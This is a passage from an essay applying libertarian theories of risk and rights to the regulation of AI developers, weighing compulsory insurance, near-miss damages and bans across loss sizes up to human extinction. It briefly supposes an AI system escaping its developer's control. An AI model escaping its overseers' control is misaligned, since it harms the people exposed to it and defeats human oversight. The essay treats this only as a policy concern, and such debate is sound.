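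Insurers' power to stop a developer also raises a problem of fairness. Under the Senate draft, a company could challenge the government in court, while an insurer could turn a developer away without giving a reason. The risk of unfair refusal is greatest with the mutual that Trout recommends, because the leading developers would own it and could use it to keep out a competitor. Sacks accused the companies that wanted a competition waiver of trying to "form a cartel", and Wright reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was also suspicious of the idea. A mandatory insurer owned by the same companies would deserve at least as much suspicion.

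The law could reduce these problems by accepting any sound form of security, including the developer's own money in a trust, a guarantee from a parent company or a contract with other developers. It could also let developers go to court if a mutual refuses to cover them. Insurers would then have much less power over the largest companies. If no one would insure Anthropic, for example, it could put $20 billion in trust. If its owners thought that was too much to risk, the decision to stop the work would be theirs.

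A duty to be covered would still stop a start-up that nobody will insure or fund. That is right if its system is dangerous enough that strangers are entitled to a guarantee of compensation, but not if insurers and investors don't understand a fairly safe product. Where it is unclear which is true, Rothbard would let the start-up continue. If the system could do catastrophic harm to strangers, it seems fairer to ask the developer for evidence of safety, since it chose to create the risk and knows far more about the system than those strangers do.

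### Three sizes of loss

The choice between compulsory insurance, near-miss damages and a ban depends heavily on how much harm a system could do. The table's assumptions are that the loss has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, that related smaller incidents happen once every ten years, and that the developer has no assets. The limit on insurance is Trout's figure of $20 billion, although insurers would probably stop near $500 million today. Near-miss damages apply only to the uninsured part of the loss.

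| Possible loss | Expected loss each year | Most that insurers would cover | Near-miss damages per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50,000 | $500 million | None |
| $50 billion | $5 million | $20 billion | $30 million |
| Extinction, at $80,000 trillion | $8 trillion | Nothing | $80 trillion |

Compulsory cover works best for the $500 million loss. If the loss is property damage, a libertarian can accept the requirement on the premise that people may impose a risk only if they can compensate for the harm. Lester could accept it because it secures a debt that the risk has already created. On either premise a ban would go too far, since a developer with cover leaves nobody worse off. Rothbard would reject both the requirement and the ban, and wait until an accident happened. On Vallentyne's reading of Nozick, cover makes no difference, because payment cannot replace the victims'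 consent.

The answer changes if the $500 million stands for 50 deaths at $10 million each. Someone who thinks that money cannot compensate the dead has to consider the probability of death instead. If the accident would kill 50 of the million people exposed to it, each person exposed faces a one-in-200-million chance of death per year. That is far below the level at which Sauer would give them any remedy, so he would let the developer continue even without insurance.

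If insurance covered $20 billion of a $50 billion loss, the developer would have to find the other $30 billion from its own assets, its investors or other developers. A libertarian who requires full security would have to stop any developer that could not raise the money, which would amount to a ban for all but the richest companies. One who accepts McCarthy's theory that imposing a risk creates a duty to compensate could let a poorer developer insure for $20 billion and pay near-miss damages for the rest. This would stop fewer developers, although it would make them pay for risks that never cause harm. But after a real accident the victims would receive only 40% of their losses, and the near-miss damages already paid would mostly have gone to other people.

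A libertarian who objects to charging for harm that never happened has to reject near-miss damages but could still accept a requirement to be covered. If the $50 billion is the value placed on 5,000 deaths, neither policy compensates the people who died, and the case for a ban again depends on how likely the accident is.

Cover cannot compensate anyone for extinction. Near-miss damages of $80 trillion would bankrupt any developer, so at these odds they would amount to a ban that took effect only after the first near miss. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in a billion, the damages would be $800 million per incident, which a large developer could pay. A libertarian who accepts McCarthy's theory might allow that as rough payment for a tiny risk, but could hardly allow a company to buy the right to impose a large risk on people who have not agreed to sell that right.

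Several premises could support a ban instead. One, on the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading of Nozick, is that nobody may cross a person's boundary without consent where compensation is impossible. No developer could obtain the consent of eight billion people. Applying this premise also requires a threshold for how much risk counts as crossing a boundary. Nozick never set one, but Sauer puts it at about a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm per year.

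Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the risk would be about 1 per cent a year, a thousand times Sauer's limit. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. But this is one researcher's estimate for AI as a whole, so a court would need evidence about a particular developer's system before using Sauer's rule to stop it.

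Another libertarian might think that a ban violates developers' rights but is justified anyway. Nozick left room for this view by not settling whether people may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe. Rothbard's theory offers less protection against catastrophe because it allows force only once an attack is imminent, and by then it may be too late to stop a system that has escaped its developer's control.

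A developer might object that stopping it would achieve nothing if a foreign rival carried on. This is a serious practical objection to a ban in one country, and Weil admits that lawsuits have the same weakness, since they may not reach developers abroad without a treaty. But the objection is a poor defence of the developer's own conduct, because Nozick's side constraints limit what each person may do to others even if someone else would do the same.
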